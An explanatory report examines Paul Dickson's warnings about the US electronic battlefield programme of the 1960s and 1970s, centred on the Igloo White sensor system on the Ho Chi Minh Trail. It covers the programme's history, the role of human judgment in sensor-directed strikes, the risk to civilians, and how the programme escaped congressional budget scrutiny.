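# Paul Dickson's warnings about remote, automated killing and the loss of human judgment

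## What was the electronic battlefield, and why did Paul Dickson write about it?

The electronic battlefield, also called the automated battlefield, was a US military programme of the 1960s and 1970s that combined remote sensors, computers and weapons to find and attack an enemy from a distance. Its best-known working part was Igloo White, which the US Air Force used to watch the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos from 1968 to 1973. The trail was a network of roads and footpaths that North Vietnam used to move troops and supplies into South Vietnam. Aircraft dropped sensors along it, a computer centre in Thailand analysed the signals, and commanders sent aircraft to bomb what the analysts had found. The American journalist Paul Dickson described the programme, and his worries about where it was heading, in *The Electronic Battlefield* (1976).

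### Dickson and his book

Dickson served in the Navy and reported for McGraw-Hill, a publisher of trade magazines, before going freelance in 1968. His first book was *Think Tanks* (1971). The electronic battlefield was a related subject because its basic design came from a think tank. Much of it was secret, and according to the biography accompanying the 2012 reissue of his book *The Electronic Battlefield*, Dickson received a grant from the Fund for Investigative Journalism to help him get Pentagon files declassified.

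The book covers more than the sensors used in Vietnam. According to Kirkus Reviews, Dickson starts with the scientists' 1966 proposal and goes on to listening devices, night-vision cameras, laser guidance, small bomblets and pilotless aircraft. He also describes a tape from a truck park on the trail, on which an engine idles, a man shouts, horns sound, and then a jet arrives and bombs go off.

The Kirkus reviewer ranked Dickson's study below *The Superwarriors* (1975), by the military reporter James Canan, and called his treatment "no model of care or penetration", but granted that he had assembled important and horrifying material in a short space. The reviewer worried more that remote control lets an administration fight without risking American lives or asking Congress to declare war. *Worldview*, a magazine about ethics and foreign affairs, also ran a notice, *The Electronic Battlefield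 by Paul Dickson* (1977). Kirkus's complaint about care is a good reason to check his account against the Air Force's own declassified histories.

Readers today may take the book to be about drones, because the 2012 reissue from FoxAcre Press presents it that way. In its description, the publisher writes of drones that attack on commands "from half a world away" and asks whether their operators can tell a band of terrorists from a wedding party. Dickson did write about the pilotless aircraft of his own day, but the publisher added the comparison with modern drone warfare 36 years after the book first appeared.

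An earlier article may also be Dickson's. On 28 January 1972 the University of Oregon's student newspaper, the Oregon Daily Emerald (1972), printed a long, sardonic piece on the electronic battlefield, on a page with no byline. It is probably a reprint of an article on the same subject that Dickson and the journalist John Rothchild published in the *Washington Monthly* in 1971. The latest events the text dates are from November 1970, which would be old news for an article written in 1972. The text also draws on *Product Engineering*, *Electronics* and *Business Week*, all magazines published by Dickson's former employer. This isn't proof, since anyone writing about the programme at the time would have used the trade press, so this report treats the article as unsigned.

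### From the barrier to Igloo White

By early 1966 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had lost faith in bombing North Vietnam as a way to stop men and supplies from moving south. Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who advised the Pentagon part-time, suggested a 160-mile barrier of minefields, barbed wire, ditches and strong points across Vietnam and Laos. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that this would take six or seven divisions and up to four years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004). McNamara went ahead anyway and asked the Jasons to study whether a barrier could work. The Jasons were a group of university scientists who worked on defence problems through a think tank, the Institute for Defense Analyses.

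Deitchman, in *An Insider's Account*, remembers devising the basic scheme with five of the Jasons in a single afternoon. The study that followed, *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, 1966), proposed replacing most of the fence with aircraft. They would sow mines across the valleys against troops on foot and drop microphones to pick up the explosions. They would also drop acoustic detectors every mile or so along the roads to detect trucks, and patrol crews would monitor these day and night and call in strikes. The scheme would need about 20 million small mines and 10,000 cluster bombs a month, and would cost about $800 million a year.

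The scientists wrote in the study that "All detected targets are struck". Detection alone would be enough for an attack, in an area they believed had almost no people in it. They acknowledged that the North Vietnamese would probably find countermeasures within months, and thought the system worth installing only as the first stage of one that kept improving.

McNamara set up a task force under Lieutenant General Alfred Starbird in September 1966, and money was no obstacle. A project member told Dickson, in a passage that Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes, that the project could have ordered 10,000 chocolate cream pies from the Army for noon the next day and no one would have questioned it.

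The ground barrier still failed. The Marines, who had to build it, disagreed with the whole idea, and in January 1968 its sensors were sent to help defend their besieged base at Khe Sanh. Melvin Laird, then defence secretary, announced the barrier's cancellation in March 1969. The mines in Laos had also proved relatively ineffective by July 1968, according to *Igloo White* (Caine, 1970), a history that Major Philip Caine prepared for the Air Force during the war. The sensors in Laos, which had begun operating on 1 December 1967 under an earlier code name, remained in use, now mainly to supply information, especially about trucks. *The War against Trucks*, a later Air Force history, counts seven successive bombing campaigns against the trail between autumn 1968 and spring 1972, all named Commando Hunt.

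### One truck's path through the system

Deitchman and colleagues estimated that a truck on the trail carried about two tons and drove at night, at 5 to 10 miles an hour. At the end of the 1960s, about 1,300 trucks were working in Laos, with perhaps 275 on the road at any moment after dark.

People decided in advance where to listen for trucks. A committee met daily at Task Force Alpha, the Air Force unit that ran the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, to choose the places for new sensors. F-4 fighters then dropped them in strings, usually of three to six. A camera photographed the ground at the moment of release, which let the staff work out each sensor's position to within about 40 to 60 metres. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*, more than 20,000 sensors were dropped in Laos, but the first generation's radio channels and codes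 allowed at most 837 to operate at once.

When a truck passed, a seismic sensor in the soil detected the vibration or an acoustic sensor hanging in the trees detected the engine noise. The sensor then transmitted a code identifying itself, before any person had done anything. This sensor activation meant only that something had shaken the ground or made a noise nearby. Thunder or an animal could also cause one.

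An EC-121, a converted airliner circling at 16,000 to 18,000 feet, received the code and, over most of the trail, relayed it automatically to Nakhon Phanom. When the plane's orbit was too far from Thailand for the link to work, the crew read the signals themselves and radioed any significant movement to the command post.

At the centre an IBM 360/65 computer sorted the activations by sensor and by minute. It updated a screen every minute and every five minutes produced a printout of the last 40, with a number from one to six for the activations that each sensor had sent in each minute. Specialists could listen to the acoustic sensors and enter a letter in place of the number: T for a truck, A for an aircraft, V for voices. (Air & Space Forces Magazine has it that only the crews in the air could hear the microphones. Caine describes the audio specialists on the ground in some detail, and he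 was writing at the time.)

An airman with the title of ground surveillance monitor read the computer's printout and had to judge whether the marks on it were a convoy. The monitor looked for activations that moved along the string from one sensor to the next. Their timing gave a direction and a speed, and their number and duration gave a rough idea of how many trucks there were. The monitor also decided whether a convoy was worth reporting, because from the end of March 1968 the centre passed on only significant groups of trucks.

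The report went by radio to the airborne command post, where controllers directing strikes over Laos decided whether to send anyone. A forward air controller, often in a slow light aircraft, could then look for the trucks and direct the strike aircraft to them, and the pilots released the bombs. Several people had to act on a detection before a truck was bombed, and any of them might let it go, so the Jasons' rule that all detected targets would be struck did not describe the system the Air Force ran.

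In November 1969 the Air Force began Commando Bolt, an operation that shortened this path. The forward air controller now sat in the control room at Nakhon Phanom, beside an intelligence officer who interpreted the sensors, and each had a screen. When sensor activations appeared, the two conferred, and they could check the activations against other sensors or have someone listen in. If they judged the target valid, they called up a map on which a line the staff called the "worm" moved along the road at the truck's computed speed. The computer displayed when the truck should reach each of several fixed points, and the controller called a strike on one of those points for the minute the truck was due there.

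The two officers still decided whether to attack, but they did so from a screen, and the bombs, which scattered over a wide area, fell where the truck was expected to be. At first, some Commando Bolt teams used slow propeller aircraft with an airborne controller, who flew only when he could see the ground. The Air Force stopped using those teams on 9 January 1970, after trouble with weather and anti-aircraft fire, but jets continued the attacks. Some jets had radar that could detect a moving vehicle, which sometimes allowed a second check, while others used radio navigation to fly to map coordinates.

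Only part of the air war ran this way. In the first Commando Hunt campaign, from November 1968 to April 1969, Igloo White helped to locate slightly more than 20 percent of the targets attacked in real time. In one chapter, Caine gives a figure of 15 percent for trucks struck, and in another, about 25 percent for trucks destroyed or damaged.

### The battlefield Westmoreland imagined

A month before Commando Bolt began, General William Westmoreland, the Army's Chief of Staff and former commander of US forces in Vietnam, described a much more ambitious system in a speech. A research group critical of US policy reprinted the speech as *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future* (1969). He foresaw battlefields under 24-hour surveillance, where data links, computer-assisted intelligence and "automated fire control" would locate, track and target the enemy almost instantaneously. The first round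 would nearly always kill, so the Army would have less need of large forces to pin an enemy down. "No more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield", he said, and he was confident that Americans would applaud developments that "replace wherever possible the man with the machine".

The speech as a whole is less extreme than those lines. Westmoreland also expected a continuing need for skilled soldiers and mobile units, and he described a system that would help the commander reach "sound and timely decisions". He did not say who, if anyone, would approve each shot once fire control was automatic, and his critics focused on this omission. The Oregon Daily Emerald article describes a computer ordering bombs onto a piece of ground for reasons nobody can reconstruct, and football crowds calling in strikes at half time. This is satire about a future system, and the article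 distinguishes the "all-Automated Battlefield" from "systems like Igloo White already in use".

Igloo White and the army Westmoreland forecast are easy to confuse because both were called the electronic battlefield. In Caine's account of Igloo White, computers sorted signals and projected where a truck would be, but they did not choose targets or release bombs. Westmoreland was forecasting a whole army built around such technology, and the test facility for it at Fort Hood, Texas, was only then being set up. Dickson's book covered both and included Westmoreland's full speech as an appendix. The Kirkus reviewer thought the speech was the biggest nightmare in the book.

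The Emerald article raises three concerns about the system then in use and the one to come. If the article is a reprint, these concerns are Dickson's and Rothchild's. The first is that sensors could not tell a soldier from a villager, so strikes based on their signals would kill indiscriminately. The second is that people ordering strikes from a distance would see a living person only as a blip on a panel and would never learn whom they had killed. The third is that Congress and the public had paid for the programme while knowing almost nothing about it. The 1976 book seems to repeat this last complaint, since Kirkus mentions Senator William Proxmire's protest that electronic warfare was curiously invisible in the defence budget.

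## Did targeting by sensor signals lead to indiscriminate strikes?

On 6 July 1970, Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin told the Senate about a system designed to "kill anything that moves", which could not tell enemy soldiers from women and children (Congressional Record, 1970). Later in the speech he said only that it "may be an indiscriminate weapon". He also feared that aircraft would scatter small explosives over wide areas, where they would go off when anyone came near. He said these could wipe out whole villages and remain a danger to civilians, as old land mines do. He was not necessarily against the programme, and said he was asking for information.

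The Oregon Daily Emerald article quotes this speech and adds some imagined accidents: a programming error wipes out a neutral village, an automated weapon fires on a surrender flag it wasn't programmed to recognize, and a faulty sensor triggers a strike on American technicians. The writer thought some of these dangers already applied to Igloo White, but the article doesn't present any of these accidents as real events.

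"Indiscriminate" could refer to three failings. A sensor may be unable to identify what set it off, the people who receive its signal may attack without checking, or the weapon may hit far more than the target. Each can occur without the others. A sensor that cannot identify anything does little harm if a pilot looks before bombing, and a cluster bomb dropped on a correctly identified truck can still hit someone 300 yards away.

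### What could a sensor identify?

The sensors could not identify a civilian, and Major General John Deane came close to saying so at Senate hearings in November 1970. The Oregon Daily Emerald quotes him as saying that the only way he knew to recognise an enemy was to hear voices over an acoustic sensor and judge from the conversation. Failing that, a commander had to rely on judgment and on knowing where friendly forces were. Deane said of the commanders he had known that "if they had doubts, they would not fire". In the words the article quotes, though, commanders had to check where friendly forces were, which would protect an American patrol but not a villager.

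Trucks were easier to recognise than people, though seismic sensors also responded to wind, rain, thunder, earth tremors and animals, "especially frogs", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Analysts filtered out much of this noise by looking for activations that moved along a string of sensors at a truck's pace. Caine reports that a November 1969 study by the Seventh Air Force, which ran the air campaign, found the analysts' truck counts very close to what forward air controllers saw, with a slight tendency to overcount large convoys. This is good evidence that analysts could count the trucks in a convoy, but the study compared their counts with trucks that someone had seen, so it did not measure how often they reported a convoy that wasn't there.

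Later sensors were more selective. In spring 1971 the Air Force tested one that detected the ignition of petrol engines, placing 44 of them alongside strings of older sensors it already trusted. *Sensors, Sensor-Related Devices and Special Uses*, a chapter of the Air Force's 1971 report on Igloo White, reports that about 80 percent of the activations matched truck movements on the older sensors. Diesel vehicles, which the new device could not detect, accounted for 12 percent of the results, and the Air Force attributed the remaining 8 percent to false alarms from weather and lightning. Operators also used the engine detectors to decide when to switch on microphones, and heard trucks half the time when they did so, compared with 6 percent when they switched them on at random.

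At the Senate hearings, an investigator asked Major Jerry Hudson whether false alarms had caused much trouble. Hudson said they had, but that the term was now "stricken from the vocabulary" and the approved phrase was "non targetable activation". The Emerald article treats the phrase as comic jargon, which it is, but it also reflects a real distinction, because an activation that an analyst had rejected did not lead to a strike.

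The North Vietnamese could also fool the sensors. They drove animals along the trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. One type of sensor detected traces of sweat and urine in the air. *The War against Trucks* suggests they may also have played recordings of truck noise. Prisoners and defectors told interrogators that troops on the trail had orders to walk slowly, whisper and cut firewood instead of snapping it, because any movement the sensors picked up might bring an immediate attack. A successful decoy wasted American bombs and endangered anyone nearby.

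### Who checked before an attack?

Much of the checking took place before any sensor went off, when officials decided where to put the sensors. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the programme at Proxmire's request. According to its 1971 report, *Cost and Effectiveness of Electronic Sensor and Surveillance Systems*, the devices were useful mainly in areas where the military took any movement of people or vehicles as evidence of unfriendly activity. Sensors there did not have to distinguish soldiers from villagers, because the military already presumed that anyone moving was an enemy.

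In Laos the American ambassador, William Sullivan, had a large part in drawing those areas. At first every string of sensors needed his approval. He wanted to keep the sensors, and the bombing they would bring, away from Lao civilians and troops loyal to the government, according to *The War against Trucks*. After the 1968 rainy season he gave up this veto along the trail but kept it farther west, where there were friendly villages. American intelligence had concluded that very few genuine noncombatants remained along the trail.

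This was a serious precaution, which Proxmire's speech does not mention, but it depended on who counted as a noncombatant. The same history gives an American estimate that as many as 43,000 North Vietnamese and Lao were building, repairing and running the road network in 1968, mostly with picks and shovels. Footsteps beside the road could be an infantryman's or a Lao labourer's, and the military treated both men as hostile.

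A second check was to look at the target. GAO wrote that after the surveillance centre reported a target, forward air controllers "normally" went to confirm it by eye and direct the strike. The Air Force tried a similar method over ten nights in January 1970, using receivers that let the crews of OV-10 observation aircraft read the sensors themselves. The sensors produced 31 patterns that looked like trucks. Before attacking, crews investigated 15 of these patterns, almost always through a night-vision scope. They saw 31 trucks, attacked 13 and destroyed 11. They did not investigate the other 16 patterns, so we can't tell from the test how many were false.

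*The War against Trucks* describes growing exceptions to the normal rules for air strikes. By the end of the 1968–69 dry season, aircraft could attack targets within 200 yards of most of the heavily used roads without a forward air controller. From December 1968, F-4s could generally bomb by radar in the zones nearest South Vietnam without the embassy's approval for each target. By spring 1969, they could also use loran, which fixes an aircraft's position from radio signals, at night and in bad weather. Neither radar nor loran let the crew see who was on the ground.

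The radar on the Navy and Marine A-6 could follow a moving vehicle but often did not show small villages. Sullivan therefore required A-6 crews to keep their attacks at least 500 yards from any inhabited village, plus an allowance for the average bombing error. Crews could follow this rule only if their maps showed every inhabited village.

In July 1971 the surveillance centre began a scheme that let the Air Force call a strike on sound alone. Until then, when microphones picked up activity in a suspected truck park or depot, the Air Force had used aerial photographs or an observer to decide where to bomb. *Sensors, Sensor-Related Devices and Special Uses* reports that by the end of the month the Air Force had set up 27 listening areas, made 40 assessments in 16 of them and called two strikes, with unknown results. Two strikes are a tiny part of the air war, but they come closer than anything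 else in the official accounts to what Proxmire had described.

The Army also used sensors inside South Vietnam and could fire artillery in response to their signals. In October 1970, two units in the north of the country recorded 1,048 activations and responded with 238 artillery missions, or about one for every four or five activations. Evidently they did not fire at everything the sensors detected, which gives Deane some support. But one group of people can set off several sensors, and the figures don't show how many activations officers ignored because they doubted them, or whether anyone saw the target before the guns fired.

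### How much ground did the weapons cover?

In February 1971 Brigadier General William Evans, the Air Force's special assistant for sensors, explained the choice of weapons at a Pentagon briefing. "We are not bombing a precise point on the ground", he said, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Ground sensors picked up sound but not images, so they could not fix each truck's position. The Air Force used area ordnance to cover the whole zone where it knew the trucks were. Evans presented this as an advantage, since darkness, bad weather and foliage no longer protected the enemy.

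According to Caine, the cluster bombs that jets generally dropped in Commando Bolt, the operation that directed strikes from screens in Thailand, covered about 3,000 feet of road and 1,100 feet on either side of the target. That is roughly 150 acres for a truck or a short convoy. Most of the bomblets would be wasted on an empty stretch of jungle road, but near a hamlet or a labourers' camp they would kill people whom no sensor had detected.

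More accurate bombs would not have solved this. The Air Force already had laser-guided bombs that could hit a single truck, but someone had to find the truck and keep a laser beam on it. Precise weapons were hardest to use when nobody could see the target, which was also when the sensors were most useful.

Air-dropped mines, by contrast, went off without anyone deciding to strike at that moment. According to GAO, F-4s dropped antipersonnel mines to injure people in truck parks and storage areas and to stop the enemy from collecting the sensors. Aircraft dropped other mines where bombs had cut a road, to hinder repairs and keep traffic from going around the gap. Caine lists three kinds that the Air Force scattered around its sensor strings. A soldier, a road worker or a child could set off a mine by stepping on it, and by then the pilot who had dropped it could not stop it.

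Proxmire's charge therefore fits the mines better than the bombing. He had warned that "we would lose control over these devices", and no one controls a mine once it has been dropped. But the Air Force was dropping them in areas it believed were almost empty of civilians. One common type, the small gravel mine, also deteriorated quickly in the heat and damp of Laos. This helped make it a military failure, but it would also have shortened the danger to civilians.

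### What did the strikes hit?

The Air Force measured its success by the number of trucks it hit, and for the 1970–71 dry season it claimed to have destroyed or damaged 20,000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Staff of a Senate foreign relations subcommittee wrote in April 1971 that most American officials, even in the Air Force, discounted such claims by about 30 percent, which would leave 14,000. The Central Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency used a formula that took off 75 percent, leaving 5,000. The Senate staff also pointed out that the Air Force's total was well above the number of trucks the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam.

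The 75 percent discount was arbitrary, as the magazine notes, and the 30 percent discount was a habit among officials, so neither was a measurement. Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, has partly defended the original claims. He found that the trucks North Vietnam imported roughly corresponded to the trucks the Air Force said it had destroyed in Laos. He thought this made the claims reasonable enough to serve as a basis for discussion, but did not prove them.

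The figures for the early campaigns give Mark's point some support. The Air Force claimed 16,000 trucks over the two dry seasons from 1968 to 1970, and North Vietnam acquired a little under 6,000 a year from 1968 through 1970, according to *The War against Trucks*. The 20,000 claimed for 1970–71 is harder to match to imports. North Vietnam did order many more trucks in 1971, but 80 percent of the Soviet ones arrived at least six weeks before its invasion of the South in March 1972, so they may have been meant for the invasion rather than to replace trucks lost on the trail. The claims also include damaged trucks, which the North Vietnamese could repair and the Air Force could then count again.

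The published totals for 1970–71 do not show how many of the claimed trucks the Air Force hit because of a sensor. Caine gives an estimate of about 25 percent, but only for the first Commando Hunt campaign, two years earlier. The results are especially poor for the strikes that depended most on sensors. Caine reports that by 14 January 1970, nobody had observed the outcome of 64 percent of the jet attacks in Commando Bolt. On one night that month, the crews of 23 attacks reported four fires and one silenced gun. Photographs later showed 19 destroyed trucks, but nothing tied them to those attacks. General Slay, a senior officer in the air campaign, later doubted that anyone could prove "that we killed a single truck with the Commando Bolt operation".

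GAO had the same difficulty with the sensor programme as a whole. To know what an attack had done, commanders needed someone to inspect the site almost immediately, but bad weather, a shortage of troops or the danger of sending them in often prevented this. GAO thought the sensors had probably saved American lives and helped destroy enemy vehicles, but it concluded that an objective evaluation of their effectiveness was not feasible.

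The disputed truck figures can't be used to estimate civilian deaths. If the intelligence agencies were right and the true figure was 5,000, many more bombs missed than the Air Force admitted, but most of those may have fallen on road and forest. If the Air Force was right, its figure still doesn't show who was in the trucks or beside them.

Direct evidence of harm to civilians is scarce. *The War against Trucks* reports that accidental bombings were less frequent in southern Laos than in northern Laos or South Vietnam, partly because few inhabited villages survived near the trail. In the most serious accident it describes, in July 1971, the crew of an AC-130 gunship wrongly reported that they were over a free-fire zone in Cambodia, received permission to attack, and killed nine Lao fishermen and wounded seven. The account mentions no ground sensors, though the gunship carried its own detection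 equipment. The people who gave permission evidently did not catch the crew's error about their location.

This is thin evidence for either side. An Air Force history would include reported accidents, but on the trail there was often no one to report them. The jungle hid the dead from the air, so analysts counted sorties, bombs, fires and secondary explosions instead. The total death toll from the bombing of Laos cannot be used as a substitute, because much of that bombing had nothing to do with sensors. In April 1971 sensor strings covered only 3.5 percent of the motorable routes in Laos. Where sensors did contribute, analysts often combined their signals with photographs, pilots' sightings and reports from teams on the ground. No one can tell from the surviving records which civilians were killed by sensor-directed strikes and which by the rest of the air war.

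### The ordinary and the legal meaning

Proxmire used "indiscriminate" in its everyday sense, for killing people without distinguishing between them. The word now has a narrower legal definition, which governments adopted in June 1977 in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. An attack is indiscriminate if the attackers do not direct it at a specific military objective, or if they use a weapon or method that cannot be aimed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires. In each case the attack must also be of a kind that strikes military targets and civilians without distinction. The definition came a year after Dickson's book and seven years after Proxmire's speech, and the United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it. The definition is therefore useful for comparison but cannot settle whether the strikes were lawful when they took place.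 The basic duty to distinguish civilians from fighters is older, and the UN General Assembly affirmed it in December 1968.

Under the 1977 definition, a cluster-bomb attack on a convoy that analysts had tracked along an empty road would probably not be indiscriminate, because it had a specific military target. A wide pattern of bomblets is not enough by itself to make an attack unlawful. The same attack beside an inhabited village might well be indiscriminate. The mines are harder to defend because their effects depended on who walked past after the aircraft had gone, though dropping them around a military depot in an empty area is different from scattering them near homes.

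The protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Under the practice GAO described, anyone who moved in a sensor area was instead presumed unfriendly unless someone had reason to think otherwise. This made little difference in areas without civilians, but elsewhere the safety of a Lao villager on the road at night depended on a forward air controller coming to look.

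## What did operators, Congress and the public know about the killing?

When no forward air controller went to look at a target, the sensor operators knew the most about it. The Oregon Daily Emerald article depicts living soldiers as blips on a panel and assumes that these operators would know almost nothing.

Dickson's book contains evidence against this picture. Someone played him a tape from a truck park in Laos, and Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes his description of it at length. For several minutes the only sounds are a single idling engine and distant artillery, followed by a man's shout, horns and a jet. After the bombs explode, the sound of the surviving trucks fades, and there are a few moments of near quiet before the anti-aircraft guns open fire.

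The magazine describes two other, more intimate recordings. On one, which the Air Force played to a Senate committee, a work crew chops at a tree to get a sensor out of its branches, and they scream as the tree falls on them. The other would make it hard to keep thinking of the man speaking as a blip. He is a North Vietnamese sergeant, telling a soldier to climb a tree and fetch a sensor's parachute because he wants to give his girlfriend the material for a dress.

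The crews of the EC-121 relay aircraft could hear such things as they happened, and so could the audio specialists Caine describes at the centre in Thailand. Each plane carried 17 or 18 people, six or seven of whom worked the sensor equipment. In December 1970 the Air Force disbanded the EC-121 wing and gave its work to the QU-22, a converted light aircraft with one pilot and a cabin full of electronics. The change was sensible, because the EC-121 was expensive to fly and exposed a large crew to enemy fire, but it also removed six or seven possible listeners from every flight.

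Even a listener learned little about the result of a strike. Dickson's description does not show how many men were in the truck park, whether any died, or whether the man who shouted was a soldier or a road worker. The Emerald writer was largely right that operators would not find out whom they had killed, but wrong that they could perceive people only as blips.

Men who fought at close range could sound much like those who killed from far away, though the image of the blip suggests that distance makes people care less about killing. Describing Igloo White, an Air Force officer told *Armed Forces Journal* in 1971, "We wire the Ho Chi Minh Trail like a drugstore pinball machine". At the Senate hearings of November 1970, according to the Oregon Daily Emerald, General Williamson praised some Army cooks who had helped kill 78 of the enemy one night and boasted that breakfast was still hot and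 on time. Another witness, describing night attacks by helicopter, said he had needed two more bulldozers to bury the dead. The Emerald's writer chose these lines to make the officers look callous, and perhaps they were, though not because they fought from a distance.

The article also asks whether sensors and drone helicopters could have produced My Lai. American infantrymen killed hundreds of villagers there in March 1968, from close enough to see whom they were shooting.

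Being close to a target does not guarantee mercy, but it lets a soldier see whom he is about to kill. A soldier at My Lai could see that he was aiming at a child, and some soldiers refused to fire. An analyst in Thailand who heard only an engine had no such reason to refuse. The worry that distance deprives operators of information doesn't depend on the idea that distance dulls feelings, and the evidence from Igloo White supports it much better. Findings about the consciences of today's drone crews would not carry over to Igloo White's staff, who worked from sound and vibration. Drone crews may sit farther from their targets, but they see far more because they watch by video, often for hours before a strike and sometimes afterwards.

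### Wars with few American dead

Distance may also affect politics at home. The Kirkus Reviews critic worries that remote control lets an administration fight more freely, but offers this as a personal judgement and doesn't attribute it to Dickson. The Oregon Daily Emerald article makes a similar point in a joke, saying that the automated battlefield will "solve the problem of how to win a war while withdrawing the troops". Proxmire raised the same worry in the Senate when he asked how far developing the system would encourage the United States to enter guerrilla wars.

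The reasoning is that soldiers' deaths turn voters against a war and presidents know it, so a technology that spares soldiers takes away a reason to stop. A Hoover Institution account supports part of this, describing how leaders of the Vietnam years looked to technology both to save service members' lives and to protect administrations from an angry public. It is harder to show that the technology prolonged the war. The public may have tolerated years of bombing in Laos because few Americans were dying there, but the government also kept much of that war secret, so the reason may instead be that few Americans knew about it.

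But Fisher proposed the barrier that became Igloo White so that the United States could stop bombing North Vietnam, and McNamara told President Johnson that it would be "persuasive evidence" of a purely defensive aim. They hoped the technology would make the war smaller. When the bombing of the North stopped in 1968, however, the Air Force moved its effort to the trail, where the new sensors could help it find targets.

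Defenders of the programme answered that a government owes it to its soldiers not to risk their lives needlessly. General Williamson said the Army was making "unusual efforts" to keep young Americans from having to stand "toe-to-toe, eyeball-to-eyeball" with an enemy who might outnumber them. GAO's view that the sensors had probably saved American lives gave this argument some support.

This is a strong reply to anyone who would keep soldiers in danger so that voters stay alert, since that would use soldiers' deaths for political ends. But the duty applies to how a government fights a war it is already in. It doesn't make the war worth fighting, and it doesn't entitle a commander to protect his own men by shifting the danger onto villagers. And if American deaths no longer bring a war to the public's attention, Congress and voters need another way to learn about it.

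### What the government disclosed, and when

In the early years, Congress and the public had very little information about the sensor programme. The office that ran it had a deliberately bland cover name, the Defense Communications Planning Group. Sketchy stories about a barrier appeared in the press in 1966 and 1967, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine the Pentagon professed only a limited interest in the idea. On 7 September 1967 McNamara announced at a press conference that plans were under way for an electronic barrier just south of the border zone between the two Vietnams. By then the project was nearly a year old and parts of it were almost complete. The barrier he announced soon failed, but the part of the project in Laos lasted.

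President Nixon did not publicly acknowledge American military involvement in Laos until March 1970. In a debate that July, printed in the Congressional Record as *U.S. Commitments Abroad and the Military Procurement Authorization Bill* (1970), Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri said that neither the Foreign Relations Committee nor the Armed Services Committee had received the pertinent facts about the war in northern Laos. Symington sat on both committees and had led an inquiry into American commitments abroad. The administration insisted on deletions from his hearing transcripts, and some testimony took about six months to clear. One ambassador, on the State Department's instructions, refused to testify unless promised that the stenographers' tapes would be burned and that the department would keep the only printed record.

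Symington was complaining about a war he described as "far from the Ho Chi Minh Trail", so his complaint is not direct evidence about Igloo White. But it does show that senators could vote money for a war without knowing about it. Senator Philip Hart of Michigan compared the Senate to a company's board of directors, which should not spend the stockholders' money before it has the facts. Proxmire extended the comparison, arguing that if the board can't find out what its officers are doing, it can at least limit what they spend.

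Proxmire had opened his own campaign three weeks earlier, in a speech on 6 July that was printed in the Congressional Record. He said that the Pentagon had spent almost $2 billion on the electronic battlefield, although Congress had never directly authorised it as a weapons system. He thought most members had never heard of it. Yet in January more than 800 defence contractors had attended a classified briefing on its future. He had already sent Laird seven questions and asked for unclassified answers.

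Senator Barry Goldwater of Arizona reacted as if Proxmire had leaked a secret. He said the programme was so highly classified that even the Armed Services Committee had not been able to hold hearings, but that he could mention it now that Proxmire had "sprung it". According to the Oregon Daily Emerald, Proxmire had taken his information from magazines that anyone could read. A few days later Goldwater praised what the equipment was doing in Laos for "our airmen and ground forces". Proxmire reminded him that the United States was not supposed to have troops in Laos. Goldwater corrected himself, saying that the equipment helped airmen in Laos and so helped the troops in South Vietnam. He then volunteered that the "real guts" of the sensor system were in Thailand. Proxmire's speech had not mentioned where the system operated or where its centre was.

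John Stennis, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, promised Proxmire answers. A subcommittee of Howard Cannon of Nevada (chair), Goldwater and Daniel Inouye of Hawaii met behind closed doors on 18, 19 and 24 November 1970. Officers laid sensors on the table, where they beeped at the disturbance in the room. Before the first witness spoke, Goldwater said the system might be "one of the greatest steps forward in warfare since gunpowder". Many military witnesses then testified to its successes. The Emerald writer complains that the senators "hardly brushed on" the question of how anyone knew who was being hit.

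The government published the transcript the following year as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Investigation into electronic battlefield program* (1971). The Emerald article quotes the witnesses freely, so critics could soon use what officers had said in private.

### How a programme could disappear into the budget

Congress normally authorises a major weapon, such as a tank or an aircraft, in an annual procurement bill, where members can find it and vote on it. The sensor programme had no such entry. GAO explained in its 1971 report that the Planning Group designed the system and assigned much of the work to the Army, Navy and Air Force. The money for that work was in the services' budgets, but they could spend it only when the Planning Group released it. GAO's cost tables list $76.4 million, less than 5 percent of the total, in the group's own budget. The rest came under headings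 such as aircraft modification, spare parts and cluster bombs. A senator could have read all three services' budgets without noticing that these entries were parts of one programme.

The Oregon Daily Emerald article calls this "segmented development" and says there was no central project office to blame when something went wrong. But the sensors in Southeast Asia did have such an office, the Planning Group, whose director reported to the Secretary of Defense through the Pentagon's head of research. Concealment was also not necessarily the main reason for the arrangement. GAO describes a hurried organisation that borrowed the staff and facilities it lacked and brought most new equipment into use in 15 to 21 months instead of about six years. The cover name was certainly meant to conceal. Scattering the budget could have been a way to save time, though it left Congress just as ignorant as deliberate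 concealment would have.

It also made the cost hard to establish, and four official estimates appeared within a year.

| Who gave the figure | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Proxmire, July 1970 | Almost $2 billion | Research, procurement, ammunition for testing and other funds |
| Stennis, in reply | No more than $1.685 billion | Spending to date, with no breakdown quoted |
| Senate subcommittee, after the November 1970 hearings | $3.25 billion | Money appropriated, some of it not yet spent |
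| GAO, 1971 | About $1.6 billion | Sensors, surveillance systems and related munitions developed under the Planning Group for Southeast Asia, fiscal years 1967 to 1971 |

The largest gap, between the subcommittee's figure and GAO's, exists at least partly because they counted different things. GAO told Proxmire that its figure left out the battlefield data systems the services were still developing and other intelligence equipment, such as night-vision devices. The figure also left out military pay, although more than 2,000 Americans were working on the sensor programmes in Southeast Asia in October 1970. GAO did not estimate the cost of these omissions, so nobody can check whether they add up to $3.25 billion.

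Stennis's figure is close to GAO's, so he was probably counting much the same things. Proxmire may have included a little more. All four estimates could be right for what they counted, because the programme's name covered both the sensors and the Army's plans for the future, and without a budget line nobody had to choose between them.

Proxmire's warning that the eventual bill might reach $20 billion had much weaker support. *Business Week* had published an estimate of that size. The Army dismissed it as "without credence", but offered no comprehensive figure of its own.

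### Could Congress have known sooner?

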